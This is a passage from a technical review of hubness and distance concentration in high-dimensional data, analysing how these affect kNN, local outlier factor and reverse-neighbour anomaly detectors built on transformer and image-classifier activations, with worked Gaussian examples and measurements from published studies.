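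The point that appears in 89 lists has an average distance to the queries of 89.5, compared with 90.5 for a typical reference point. Distances from one query have a standard deviation of only 0.87, so this one-unit advantage is more than one standard deviation. The advantage matters even more because only the very nearest points make a query's list. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the gap between two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps growing with dimension once the dimension is high enough. The theorem applies to two points that are closer to the centre than average, each by a different fixed number of standard deviations.

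In the Gaussian example, the gap levels off at about one unit. The standard deviations 90.5 and 128 are $\sqrt{2d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, so their ratio doesn't depend on $d$. The table would look much the same at 1,000 or 100,000 dimensions, and only $n$ and $k$ would change it. The calculation fails in low dimensions, where a query's nearest neighbours are the points in its own small region and a central point elsewhere is too far away to be among them.

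Radovanović and colleagues cite a theorem that Newman and Rinott proved in 1985 for data with independent, identically distributed coordinates. If the number of dimensions goes to infinity first and the number of points afterwards, the chance that a given point is any other point's nearest neighbour goes to zero, while the variance of $N_1$ goes to infinity, so a vanishing share of points fills nearly all the nearest-neighbour places. If the number of points goes to infinity first, hubness disappears. Hubness therefore depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of points, and with 4,096 independent dimensions no practical reference set has enough points to avoid it. With 20 dimensions, which may be closer to the intrinsic dimension of real data, the simulations above gave a k-skewness of about 2.

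Angiulli (2018), in *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces*, later derived an exact closed formula for the k-occurrence of a given point in a finite number of dimensions.

### Density gradients as a rival explanation

According to the summary in *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), Low and colleagues argued in 2013 that hubs are caused by a density gradient, meaning that points are more crowded in some places than in others, and that high dimension alone doesn't cause them. Where the density changes, a point has more potential neighbours on its more crowded side, so its nearest neighbours tend to lie in that direction. Points near the density peak therefore appear in more nearest-neighbour lists.

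Boundaries create gradients too, because the density drops to zero beyond them. If points are spread evenly over a square, those near an edge only have neighbours further in. This affects few points in two dimensions but nearly all of them in high dimensions. In a square with sides of length 1, 19% of the points are within 0.05 of an edge, while in a 20-dimensional cube of the same side length, 88% are within 0.05 of a face.

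The best evidence for this view comes from a high-dimensional dataset with no gradient. Salvy and colleagues drew 20,000 points uniformly from the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions, where there is neither a peak nor an edge, and hubness disappeared. The calculation above gives the same result. If every reference point has a norm of exactly 64, the squared norms are all equal, and every point should appear in ten lists, apart from chance variation. The distances are still highly concentrated, so concentration can occur without hubs. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes in treating hubness as a result of high-dimensional geometry, whatever the distribution.

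Radovanović and colleagues had found the same exception. Normally distributed data centred on zero showed no hubness under cosine distance, which ignores vector length. They explained that no vector is then more central than any other. In an earlier paper, *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data* (2009), they also considered points scattered evenly through unlimited space. In theory, such points produce no hubs, but hubs appeared in their simulations as soon as they added boundaries.

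Radovanović later co-wrote a paper that combines the two accounts, *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016). It treats a density gradient and high dimension as joint requirements for hubs. A gradient isn't enough in one dimension because a point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side. This maximum is 5 in two dimensions and 11 in three, and it grows exponentially after that. High dimension allows hubs to form, and the gradient determines which points become hubs. In Gaussian data, density peaks at the centre, so the points closest to the centre are also those in the densest region.

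The accounts differ more on where hubs should lie when the data have several peaks. In *Localized Centering*, Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) simulated word counts from documents, scaled every vector to length 1 and compared vectors by their inner products. With 2,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, the hubs were the vectors most similar to the overall mean. With 10,000 vectors in 500 dimensions, the k-skewness was higher, at 5.9, but k-occurrence had a correlation of only 0.18 with similarity to the overall mean. Its correlation with similarity to the mean of a vector's own 20 nearest neighbours was 0.77, so these hubs were local. In a preliminary analysis in *Explaining Hubness by the Expected k-occurrences*, Reyes (2025) likewise finds that central points do not necessarily have a higher k-occurrence.

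The same simulations show that dividing vectors by their length, as some detectors do, doesn't always remove hubs. All the vectors had length 1, but they crowded into one part of the sphere because word counts are never negative. Removing hubs requires evenly spread directions as well as equal lengths.

### Queries against a fixed reference set

Nearly all of these studies compare every point in a dataset with every other point. An anomaly detector instead compares new queries with a fixed reference set, so the queries never appear in each other's nearest-neighbor lists. This difference matters little for normal queries, because a reference point compared with all the others behaves much like a new query from the same source. The Gaussian calculation applies to both settings.

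The counts have to be judged differently, however, because with $m$ queries and $n$ reference points the average k-occurrence is $mk/n$ instead of $k$. If 1,000 queries search 10,000 reference points with $k = 10$, the average is 1, and requiring a hub to appear in 100 neighbour lists would be far too strict. The k-skewness also has a baseline above zero. If every query picked its neighbours at random, it would be about $1/\sqrt{mk/n}$. In this example, that is 1.0 with 1,000 queries and about 0.3 with 10,000, so a small test can show considerable skewness without any hubs.

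Anomalous queries come from a different distribution than the reference set. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, analysed that situation for tasks such as finding a word's translation, in which a program turns the word into a vector and looks for the nearest vector in a fixed vocabulary. They show that if the queries average out to the centre of the reference set, then for any two reference points $y_1$ and $y_2$,

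$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - y_2 \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - y_1 \rVert^2 = \lVert y_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert y_1 \rVert^2 ,$$

whatever else is true of the queries. The more central reference point keeps its whole advantage even if the queries look nothing like the reference set.

The advantage matters more when the queries are closer to the centre, because the luck term is smaller for shorter queries. In the Gaussian example, if the queries were half as long, a reference point three standard deviations low would appear in well over 1,000 lists instead of 480.

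The hubs can change if the queries are off-centre. Suppose that all the anomalies are shifted by $\delta$ units in the same direction. Reference points that lie further in that direction are then closer to all of them, which adds a term with a standard deviation of $2\delta$ to the ranking. For the 16.5-unit shift from the previous section, this standard deviation is 33, which is small compared with the 90.5 from the squared norm, so mostly the same reference points act as hubs. For a 64-unit shift it is 128, and a reference point's position along the shift affects its rank more than its closeness to the centre does. Hubs counted with normal queries may therefore differ from the hubs for such anomalies.

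Real search systems, which also compare queries with a fixed collection, provide some evidence. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) counted how often a search program visited each stored vector while answering queries. The counts became more skewed as the dimension rose under Euclidean distance, but under cosine distance they were not dramatically skewed even with 1,536 dimensions. The counts include vectors that the program passed on its way to the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about neighbour lists.

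### Which neighbour, or how far away

Hubness concerns which points appear in the neighbour lists. The kNN score uses only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, so whether that neighbour is a hub doesn't affect the score. In the Gaussian example, deleting the most central 2% of the reference points would remove more than 40% of the entries in the lists. But other points at almost the same distance would replace them, and the distance to the tenth neighbour would rise only from about 87.8 to 88.0. This rise is smaller than the standard deviation of normal queries' scores, which is about 0.5. It would also be nearly the same for every normal query, so a threshold set after the deletion would offset most of it.

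Methods that use the identity of the neighbours are more vulnerable to hubs. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives a query the most common label among its neighbours. If the reference point that appears in 89 lists is mislabelled, it adds a wrong vote 89 times, compared with 10 times for a mislabelled point with an average k-occurrence.

Hubness doesn't necessarily increase the total number of wrong votes. In their 2009 paper, Radovanović and colleagues found that the share of neighbours with different labels in the 50 real datasets had almost no correlation with k-skewness (about 0.03) but a strong one (0.85) with how often points in the same cluster had different labels. High dimension mainly concentrated the mismatches on a few "bad" hubs. A point can also become a hub for a good reason, such as being a typical example of a common kind of input. Nielsen and colleagues reserve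 the term nuisance hub for a point that is a hub only because distances concentrate.

Radovanović and colleagues state that hubness does not occur when a point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed distance of it, instead of the nearest $k$. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) repeats this and calls the reason unclear. The Gaussian example suggests that the statement is too strong. If the distance is set so that points have ten neighbours on average, the reference point that was in 89 lists would still have more than 70 neighbours. Using a fixed distance does remove the asymmetry, because two points within that distance are always each other's neighbours. With ranked lists, the hub appears in 89 lists but has only ten places in its own. Ranking also gives a query far from all the data ten neighbours, and many of them are likely to be hubs, however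 far away they are.

A query's local outlier factor score depends on its distances from its nearest neighbours and on the density around those neighbours. If a hub is among the neighbours of 89 queries, the density around that hub affects all 89 scores.

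## What has been measured in transformer activations

Real transformer activations have hubs, but much weaker ones than the Gaussian example with 4,096 independent coordinates predicts. Their strength varies by model.

### Hubs among ordinary snippets of text

Nielsen and colleagues counted hubs in Pythia, Mistral, OPT, Llama-3 and OLMo, five open language models that each have about 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers. The inputs were 50,000 snippets of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections: books (Bookcorpus), Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and a mixture that includes web pages, code and research papers (Pile10k). For each snippet, they took the last-layer activation at the last token and found its ten nearest neighbours among the other snippets. They counted a snippet as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 nearest-neighbour lists, ten times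 the average. The table gives the results for Pile10k.

| Model | Hubs | k-skewness | Largest k-occurrence | Hubs after dividing each vector by its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 12.4 | 887 | 156 |
| Mistral | 292 | 43.3 | 2,723 | 201 |
| OPT | 181 | 11.0 | 700 | 180 |
| Llama-3 | 85 | 4.1 | 279 | 34 |
| OLMo | 41 | 3.6 | 220 | 41 |

Pythia's hubs make up 0.8% of the snippets and fill about 15% of the places in the lists, while Llama's fill about 2%. In the Gaussian example, the most central 2% of the points filled more than 40%. Except for Mistral's, the k-skewness values lie between those Radovanović and colleagues found for normal data with 20 and 100 independent coordinates. The comparison is rough because those simulations used fewer points and a smaller $k$.

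By a rough calculation, the snippet that appears in 2,723 lists accounts for about half of Mistral's k-skewness of 43.3. On the other two collections, Mistral's k-skewness is 11.4 and 7.4.

Dividing by length lowers the k-skewness to 6.2 for Pythia and 3.1 for Llama. It changes almost nothing for OPT and OLMo, probably because their last-layer vectors already have nearly equal lengths. For Mistral, the paper reports a k-skewness of exactly 70.69 after the division on all three collections, which can't be right. If ten snippets appeared in every list and the rest in none, the k-skewness would be

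$$\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = 70.69 \quad \text{with } p = \frac{10}{50{,}000} ,$$

but the largest k-occurrences in those rows are only 596, 462 and 416. The paper does report ten snippets in nearly every list for Mistral under a different similarity measure, so the numbers may have ended up in the wrong rows.

Distances between snippets concentrate, though less tightly than in a Gaussian. Nielsen and colleagues judge concentration by whether histograms of the distances show a gap between zero and the smallest values. For Pythia on Bookcorpus, every distance is above 15 and only two are below 20. Such a gap is weaker evidence of concentration than a small relative variance, because distances can all be far from zero and still differ a lot from each other.

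They conclude that these are nuisance hubs, because the hubs are mostly unrelated in meaning to the snippets that have them as neighbours. One Pythia hub, a list of citations about packing boxes, is among the ten nearest neighbours of a passage about somebody who studied in Rio. However, the last layer prepares the prediction of the next word, so two snippets on different topics can have similar activations because similar words could follow. One OLMo hub ends in "The", and a snippet that has it as a neighbour ends in "the". The examples show that the neighbours differ in topic, but not that geometry alone made them neighbours.

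The hubs can also be atypical text. Mistral's five biggest hubs on Pile10k are all garbled like spam pages, and one contains the words "He loads prepare a heavy energy for page". Perhaps a model produces an activation close to the average when it can't predict what comes next. If so, garbled queries might also land near the centre, where a distance-based detector would rate them as normal.

### Hubness during training

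Pythia's developers published intermediate versions of the model, which makes it possible to follow the hubs through training. These are the counts for Pile10k.

| Training step | Hubs | k-skewness | Hubs after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 77 | 4.5 | 71 |
| 16,000 | 324 | 15.0 | 183 |
| 64,000 | 484 | 45.4 | 152 |
| 143,000 (final) | 404 | 12.4 | 156 |

The vectors have 4,096 dimensions at every step, so dimension alone can't explain the rise from no hubs to hundreds. Training changes how the activations are spread through the space. By step 64,000, most of the hubs also depend on differences in the vectors' norms, because dividing each vector by its norm removes about two thirds of them. The other two collections show the same rise and the same smaller decline at the end. With only five checkpoints, the peak could lie anywhere between steps 16,000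 and 143,000.

These counts are limited evidence about detectors. The five models date from 2022 to 2024. The snippets are short pieces of ordinary text, so the data include no attacks. Each snippet served as both a query and a reference point, so the data also include no comparison of anomalous queries with a normal reference set. The counts cover only the last layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) omits that layer from most of its plots because a final normalisation step, absent from the other layers, drastically changes its vectors. The geometry may be quite different for a detector that reads layer 16.

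### Useful hubs in next-token prediction

Next-token prediction in a language model resembles a nearest-neighbour search. The model takes the dot product of the last activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues treat $1 - p(y \mid x)$ as the distance between a context $x$ and a token $y$, so the ten most probable tokens are the context's ten nearest neighbours.

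They prove that this distance does not concentrate as the vectors get longer, unless the model's predictions become uniform. With $v$ tokens in the vocabulary, the probabilities add to 1, so the mean distance is $1 - 1/v$. The variance is the average squared difference between the probabilities and $1/v$, which shrinks to zero only if every token becomes equally likely. Otherwise, by Durrant and Kabán's converse theorem, the distances can't concentrate. In practice, most distances are very close to 1 because nearly all tokens are very unlikely, but the few likely tokens have clearly smaller distances.

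Hubs still appear, and they are far stronger than those among snippets. The k-skewness is above 40 for every model and collection, and each model has at least one token that is among the ten most likely for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 contexts. The top hubs are newlines, commas and words such as "the" and "and". For Pythia on Pile10k, a hub's k-occurrence has a rank correlation of 0.71 with how common the token is in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with how common it is in Bookcorpus, so which tokens are hubs depends on the kind of text. Pythia's top prediction for a Pile10k snippet is correct 39% of the time when it is a hub, compared with 28% otherwise.

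Removing these hubs would make the model worse, because they reflect how often words occur. Some hubs in a detector's reference set could likewise reflect how common a kind of request is.

Hubs can occur without visible concentration when the stored token vectors are compared by Euclidean distance. For Llama, these distances go down to zero, yet one token appears in 75,630 neighbour lists. Many of the top hubs here are junk, such as odd runs of punctuation and line breaks, and their k-occurrence is unrelated to how often the tokens are used.

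### A few enormous coordinates

In the Gaussian example, all coordinates had the same spread. In most transformers, a few coordinates reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces the first report of such coordinates to a 2021 study of GPT-2.

Massive activations are one of two kinds of outlier that researchers distinguish. They are enormous values that occur only at certain token positions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as concentrated at a single position and largely unchanged from one input to the next. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they arise in a few early layers and persist through the middle ones because each layer adds its output to its input.

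Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for massive activations in recent models using 5,000 texts. They use a definition by Mingjie Sun and others, which counts a coordinate as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median in the same activation. Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 have at least one massive coordinate. The largest values range from the hundreds in the Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma-3-27B. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, have peak values 14 to 23 times lower than conventional models of similar size. Because models vary this much, measurements from one shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. Massive activations may also be avoidable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model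 that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by changing the training algorithm.

Outlier dimensions are coordinates that are extreme on most inputs. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its typical value across 50,000 inputs is among the top 1% of all values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38 in the last layers of eight models, with 12 in Llama-3-8B, but no massive activations. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push the prediction towards common tokens. Setting the 12 in Llama-3-8B to zero reduced its next-token accuracy from 49% to 42%.

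A numerical example shows how one such coordinate can affect Euclidean distance. Chen and colleagues report an activation in Qwen3-8B with a coordinate of 17,664 and a median absolute value of 3.14. Suppose that the other 4,095 coordinates are independent and normally distributed around zero with that median absolute value. Their standard deviation is then about 4.7, and two activations that differ only in these coordinates are about 421 units apart. The table shows how the distance changes with the difference in the huge coordinate.

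| Difference in the huge coordinate | Distance between the activations | Share of squared distance from that coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 0% |
| 1% (177 units) | 457 | 15% |
| 5% (883 units) | 979 | 81% |
| Huge in one activation, ordinary in the other (about 17,664 units) | 17,669 | 99.9% |

A huge coordinate that never changes has no effect on the distance between two activations, because it cancels in the subtraction. If it differs by 5%, it contributes more to the distance than all the other coordinates combined. In the last row, the distance would hardly change whether the two activations agreed or disagreed completely in the other 4,095 coordinates.

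A large reference set reduces the huge coordinate's effect on the kNN score. If the coordinate varies by a few percent among normal inputs, many reference points will have nearly the same value as the query, and the query's nearest neighbours will be among them. The coordinate then affects which points are neighbours but adds little to the score. But if no activation in the reference set has a similar value, the score rises sharply whatever else the query contains. Macocco and colleagues say massive activations often occur at punctuation marks, so this could happen if the query ends in a full stop and the reference inputs don't. Averaging activations over all positions would include the massive ones in every vector.

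Such a coordinate also reduces concentration. If it varies enough to dominate the distances, the data behave almost as if they lay on a line, where strong hubs cannot form. Someone building a detector could therefore measure little hubness even though the distances reflect almost nothing but that coordinate.

### A shared mean and a dominant direction

The average cosine similarity between transformer activations is usually positive, whereas it would be zero if they pointed in random directions. Researchers call this property anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes vectors that lie in a narrow cone even when their content is unrelated, and cites work suggesting that the attention mechanism itself may be responsible.

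Schulte and Rügamer measured the average cosine between last-token activations for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. It was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia, with little change from layer to layer. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models this by writing each activation as

$$h_i = \mu + \sigma \epsilon_i ,$$

where $\mu$ is a mean that all activations at the layer share, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. In this model, a cosine of 0.8 means that the shared mean supplies about 80% of an activation's squared length.

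The shared mean cancels out of Euclidean distances, but it affects detectors that first divide each vector by its length. This division removes the hubs from normal data centred on zero. With a large shared mean, however, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction and have similar lengths, so the division mostly rescales them by about the same factor and the hubs remain. Subtracting the mean before dividing avoids this.

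Prompt length also affects detectors that average activations over all the tokens of a prompt. Averaging $n$ tokens keeps $\mu$ but divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, if the noise is independent from token to token. The average for a 500-token prompt is then five times closer to $\mu$ than the average for a 20-token prompt. Short prompts would look anomalous only because of their length, and long prompts in the reference set would be near the centre, where hubs form.

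Activations also vary much more along some directions than along others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in layers with very large activations, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of directions to reach the same share. If one direction accounts for half of the variance, the participation ratio $d_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed 4, however many coordinates the vectors have. Euclidean distances would then hardly concentrate, though Mahalanobis distances still would.

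In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) link the dominant direction to attention. They compared transformers with Mamba models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size, and found that Mamba's activations spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, which alternates the two designs, the leading direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed.

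The dominant direction seems to have less effect on which points are neighbours. For 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared each token's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in Pythia and in Mamba. The lists overlapped heavily at corresponding depths. Pythia's leading direction also held no more factual information than Mamba's evenly spread directions. A detector could therefore find sensible neighbours even when one uninformative direction dominates the variance.

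### Intrinsic dimension by layer

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are usually in the tens. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) estimated it at every layer of five models and found values on the order of 10 throughout. Nielsen and colleagues later used the same models and snippets. In four of the models, the dimension rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. Other studies report similar values. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peak dimensions of 19 to 22 in six smaller models, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38.

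Every model in the Pile10k table has a k-skewness above the value of about 2 for simulated 20-dimensional normal data, even though the last layer in most of them is well past the main peak in estimated dimension. The dimension estimates may be too low, or the activations may be more concentrated near their centres than Gaussian data. If hubness follows the estimated dimension, the middle layers should have more hubs than the last one.

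Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates do not measure intrinsic dimension. A network layer can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a limited factor, and they prove that such a transformation can't increase the dimension of the data. Yet the estimates for Llama, Mistral and Pythia rise over the early layers. For language models, the true intrinsic dimension is zero by the usual definitions, because prompts are made of discrete tokens and can only produce isolated points.

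The dimension estimates track how similar the distances to near neighbours are. Schulte and Rügamer found that activations move apart from layer to layer, and that in the early layers the distances to the first and the 64th neighbour grow by similar amounts, which raises the estimate. The number of coordinates can't explain the rise, because it is the same at every layer. Someone building a detector can still use the estimate to measure local distance concentration, regardless of how well it reflects the true dimension.

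The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of inputs. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared snippets ending in nouns with snippets ending in prepositions. The noun snippets had the higher estimate at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but they included over 2,600 different nouns, while the preposition snippets included only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 snippets per word, the preposition snippets had the higher estimate.

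Activations cluster by the last word of the snippet. Osman and colleagues built sets of 10,000 snippets in which each final noun occurred equally often, then checked how many of a snippet's nearest neighbours ended in the same noun. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of them did. In the final layers of the most varied sets, the share fell to between 20% and 40%, still far above chance. If each noun occurs $m$ times, only $m - 1$ other snippets share a given snippet's last word, so an estimate based on more neighbours than that has to include snippets from other clusters. The estimates changed at the predicted point in all eight models they tested.

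The same limit applies to the kNN score. If $k = 50$ and only 20 reference inputs end in the same word as the query, the query's 50th neighbour has to be an input that ends in a different word. The score may then be high because the word is rare in the reference set, even if the request is ordinary. Many chat formats provide a closing marker, and always reading the activation at that same marker would remove this source of variation.

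Unusual inputs can raise or lower the estimated dimension. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in their collections, the peak in the middle layers disappeared and the estimate stayed low. Osman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin and others in which false answers had a higher estimated dimension than correct ones. Neither result shows what score a detector would give these inputs, because a set of activations can have a low dimension and still lie far from the reference set.

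## Nearest-neighbour and local-density detectors

The kNN score uses only the reference points nearest to the query, but when distances concentrate and the reference set has no clusters, it almost exactly tracks the query's distance from the centre of the data. Under these conditions, the local outlier factor and reverse-neighbour counts also largely track that distance. The three methods differ mainly in how they handle clusters.

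### The kNN detector on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues built their detector on image classifiers. They store each training image's activation just before the final layer, divided by its length, and compute a new image's kNN score against these vectors. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass.

Their largest test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data. The anomalies come from four other collections: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. The table gives the average share of anomalies missed at a 5% false positive rate. Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together in activation space.

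| Network | Training | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 55% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive | 38% | 63% |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 38% | 63% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of anomaly. With contrastive training, the kNN detector missed 16% of the textures but 59% of the images from one scene collection.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 1,000 for ImageNet, which they also give as the number of training images per class. The neighbourhood can therefore span a whole class. If an image's nearest neighbours all come from one class, its score is the distance to the farthest member of that class. The reference set can also be much smaller than the full training set. With a random 1% of the training images and $k = 10$, which keeps the same proportion, the detector missed 39% of anomalies,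 compared with 38% using the full set.

By 2025, other methods had outperformed the plain kNN score. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten scores on ImageNet with five collections of anomalies. The kNN score came fourth, missing 39% of the anomalies. NNGuide, which combines neighbour distances with the classifier's own confidence, missed 28%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kNN missed 10.7%, and a score based only on the classifier's outputs missed 10.0%.

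### What the kNN score measures when distances concentrate

Without division by length, the ImageNet detector missed about 99% of anomalies instead of 38%. A detector that flagged images at random would miss 95%, so the anomalies were getting lower scores than the normal images. Sun and colleagues explain that the anomalous images produced shorter vectors, and that shorter vectors are closer to the reference set.

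The Gaussian example from the earlier sections, with $n$ reference points in $d$ dimensions, shows how strongly the score depends on length. Across the reference points, the squared distance from a query $q$ has a mean of $\lVert q\rVert^2 + d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d + 4\lVert q\rVert^2}$. The $k$-th nearest point lies where a share $k/n$ of the distances is smaller, so

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(q)^2 \approx \lVert q\rVert^2 + d - z\sqrt{2d + 4\lVert q\rVert^2} ,$$

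where $z$ is the number of standard deviations below the mean that cuts off a share $k/n$ of a bell curve. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, gives a version for independent coordinates with any common distribution.

With $d = 4{,}096$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $z$ is 3.09. A query of average length has a squared score of $4{,}096 + 4{,}096 - 484 = 7{,}708$, so its distance is 87.8. The subtracted term hardly varies between normal queries, so the squared score is roughly the query's squared distance from the centre plus a constant.

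The squared distance of normal queries from the centre has a standard deviation of 90.5, which gives their squared scores a standard deviation of about 87. Chance differences in where the reference points lie add only about 15. The correlation between the squared score and the squared distance from the centre is therefore about 0.99, but it falls to about 0.87 at $k = 1$ because the single nearest distance is more variable. The extra variation is noise, because these data have no local structure.

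The formula depends on the query's length but not its direction. Suppose one coordinate of a query is 64, which is 64 standard deviations from the mean, and the other 4,095 are zero. That coordinate is extremely anomalous, but the query's length is 64, the same as that of a typical normal query, so its score is also 87.8.

Sun and colleagues justify the score as an estimate of density, because a large distance to the $k$-th neighbour means that the surroundings are sparse. The estimated density is proportional to one over the distance raised to the power of the dimension. A ResNet-50 activation has 2,048 dimensions, so a distance only 1% longer makes the estimated density about 700 million times lower. That factor can't be taken literally, but it doesn't affect the detector, which only uses the ranking of the distances.

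Dividing by length removes $\lVert q\rVert^2$ as a source of variation in the score. If the reference vectors share a mean direction, the score then depends mostly on the angle between the query and that direction. If they have no such direction and no clusters, the score varies almost entirely by chance.

### Clusters, and a hub that hides an anomaly

When the data form clusters, the kNN score is more informative than distance from the overall mean. If the query's nearest cluster has many more than $k$ points, the formula applies to that cluster alone, so the score tracks the distance to that cluster's centre.

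Suppose that half of the 10,000 reference points are recipes and half are computer code. Each half forms a Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and the two centres are 100 units apart. An anomaly drawn with the same spread around the midpoint between the clusters is about 64 units from the overall mean, while normal queries are about 81 units from it. A detector that used distance from the overall mean would therefore rate the anomaly as more normal than any normal query. The kNN score with $k = 10$ is about 88 for normal queries, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and about 101 for the anomaly, so the anomaly is easy to detect.

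A single hub can undo this advantage if $k = 1$. Suppose the builder accidentally includes a garbled prompt in the reference set, and its activation lies at the overall mean. (Garbled snippets were the biggest hubs in Mistral on one text collection.) The garbled prompt is about 81 units from a normal query, while the nearest member of the query's own cluster is about 87 units away. The garbled prompt is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every normal query, and normal scores drop to about 81. The anomaly is 64 units from the garbled prompt, so its score drops from about 100 to 64. The detector misses the anomaly because its score is now well below the normal scores.

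With $k = 10$, the garbled prompt is only one of the anomaly's ten nearest neighbours, and the distance to the tenth is still about 101. Hiding the anomaly would take ten such prompts. A larger $k$ therefore protects against a few bad reference points but makes the score less local.

### A false alarm from a sparse region

The kNN score can also raise false alarms when one cluster is more spread out than another. Suppose the reference set has 9,900 recipes and 100 legal letters, with centres 100 units apart. The recipes have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and the letters 1.2. A normal recipe scores about 88, but a normal letter scores about 107, because letters vary more and there are fewer of them. If letters are also 1% of the normal inputs used to set the threshold, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would fall between the two groups' scores. The detector would then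 flag nearly every letter and almost no recipes.

The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this because it compares the density around the query with the density around its neighbours. In a small example, the reference points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the query is at 6, and $k = 2$.

1. Find the query's two nearest reference points. These are 3 and 2, at distances of 3 and 4.
2. Find each neighbour's distance to its own second-nearest reference point. This is 2 for the point at 3, and 1 for the point at 2.
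3. Replace each of the query's distances with the neighbour's figure from step 2 if that is larger. Neither is, so the average stays at 3.5.
4. Do the same for each neighbour. The point at 3 has distances of 1 and 2 to its neighbours, averaging 1.5. The point at 2 has distances of 1 and 1, but one of its neighbours is the point at 3, whose own figure of 2 replaces the distance. Its average is therefore 1.5 too.
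5. Divide the query's average by each neighbour's average and take the mean, which gives $3.5 / 1.5 = 2.33$.

Multiplying all the positions by ten would multiply the kNN score by ten but leave LOF at 2.33. In the letters example, a normal letter has a LOF close to 1 because its neighbours are other letters, whose surroundings are just as sparse.

This only works if a letter's nearest neighbours are other letters. If the centres were 30 units apart instead of 100, a normal letter would be closer to the tighter recipe cluster than to the other letters. All ten of its neighbours would be recipes, most of them hubs near the centre of their cluster. Its LOF would be about 1.17, compared with about 1.01 for normal recipes, with a standard deviation of about 0.006, so the letter would be a false alarm.

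Concentration pushes LOF values towards 1, but they can still reveal anomalies. In the single-cluster Gaussian example, an anomaly with a 5% larger spread in every coordinate has a LOF of only about 1.03. The LOF values of normal points vary so little that the anomaly still stands out by about four standard deviations, almost as much as under the kNN score.

On real images, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Sun and colleagues found that LOF missed 40% of anomalies and kNN missed 11% using the same contrastively trained network. LOF may have done worse because the classes are about equally dense after contrastive training, so that comparing a point's density with its neighbours' would only add noise. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

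### Counting reverse neighbours

A detector can also use the query's k-occurrence, which is the number of reference points that would have the query among their own $k$ nearest neighbours. A query with a low count is likely to be an anomaly. To compute the count, the detector finds how many reference points are closer to the query than to their $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set.

The simulations in *Hubs in Space* showed that outlying points tend to be antihubs. *Reverse Nearest Neighbors in Unsupervised Distance-Based Outlier Detection* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2015) develops this connection. It also argues that distance-based scores can show more contrast in high dimensions, against the prevailing view that concentration makes all points look like almost equally good outliers.

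Most antihubs are not outliers. In the Gaussian example, a detector that flagged every query with a count of zero would have a false positive rate above 40%, because that share of ordinary points appears in no neighbour lists and so has the same count as the anomalies.

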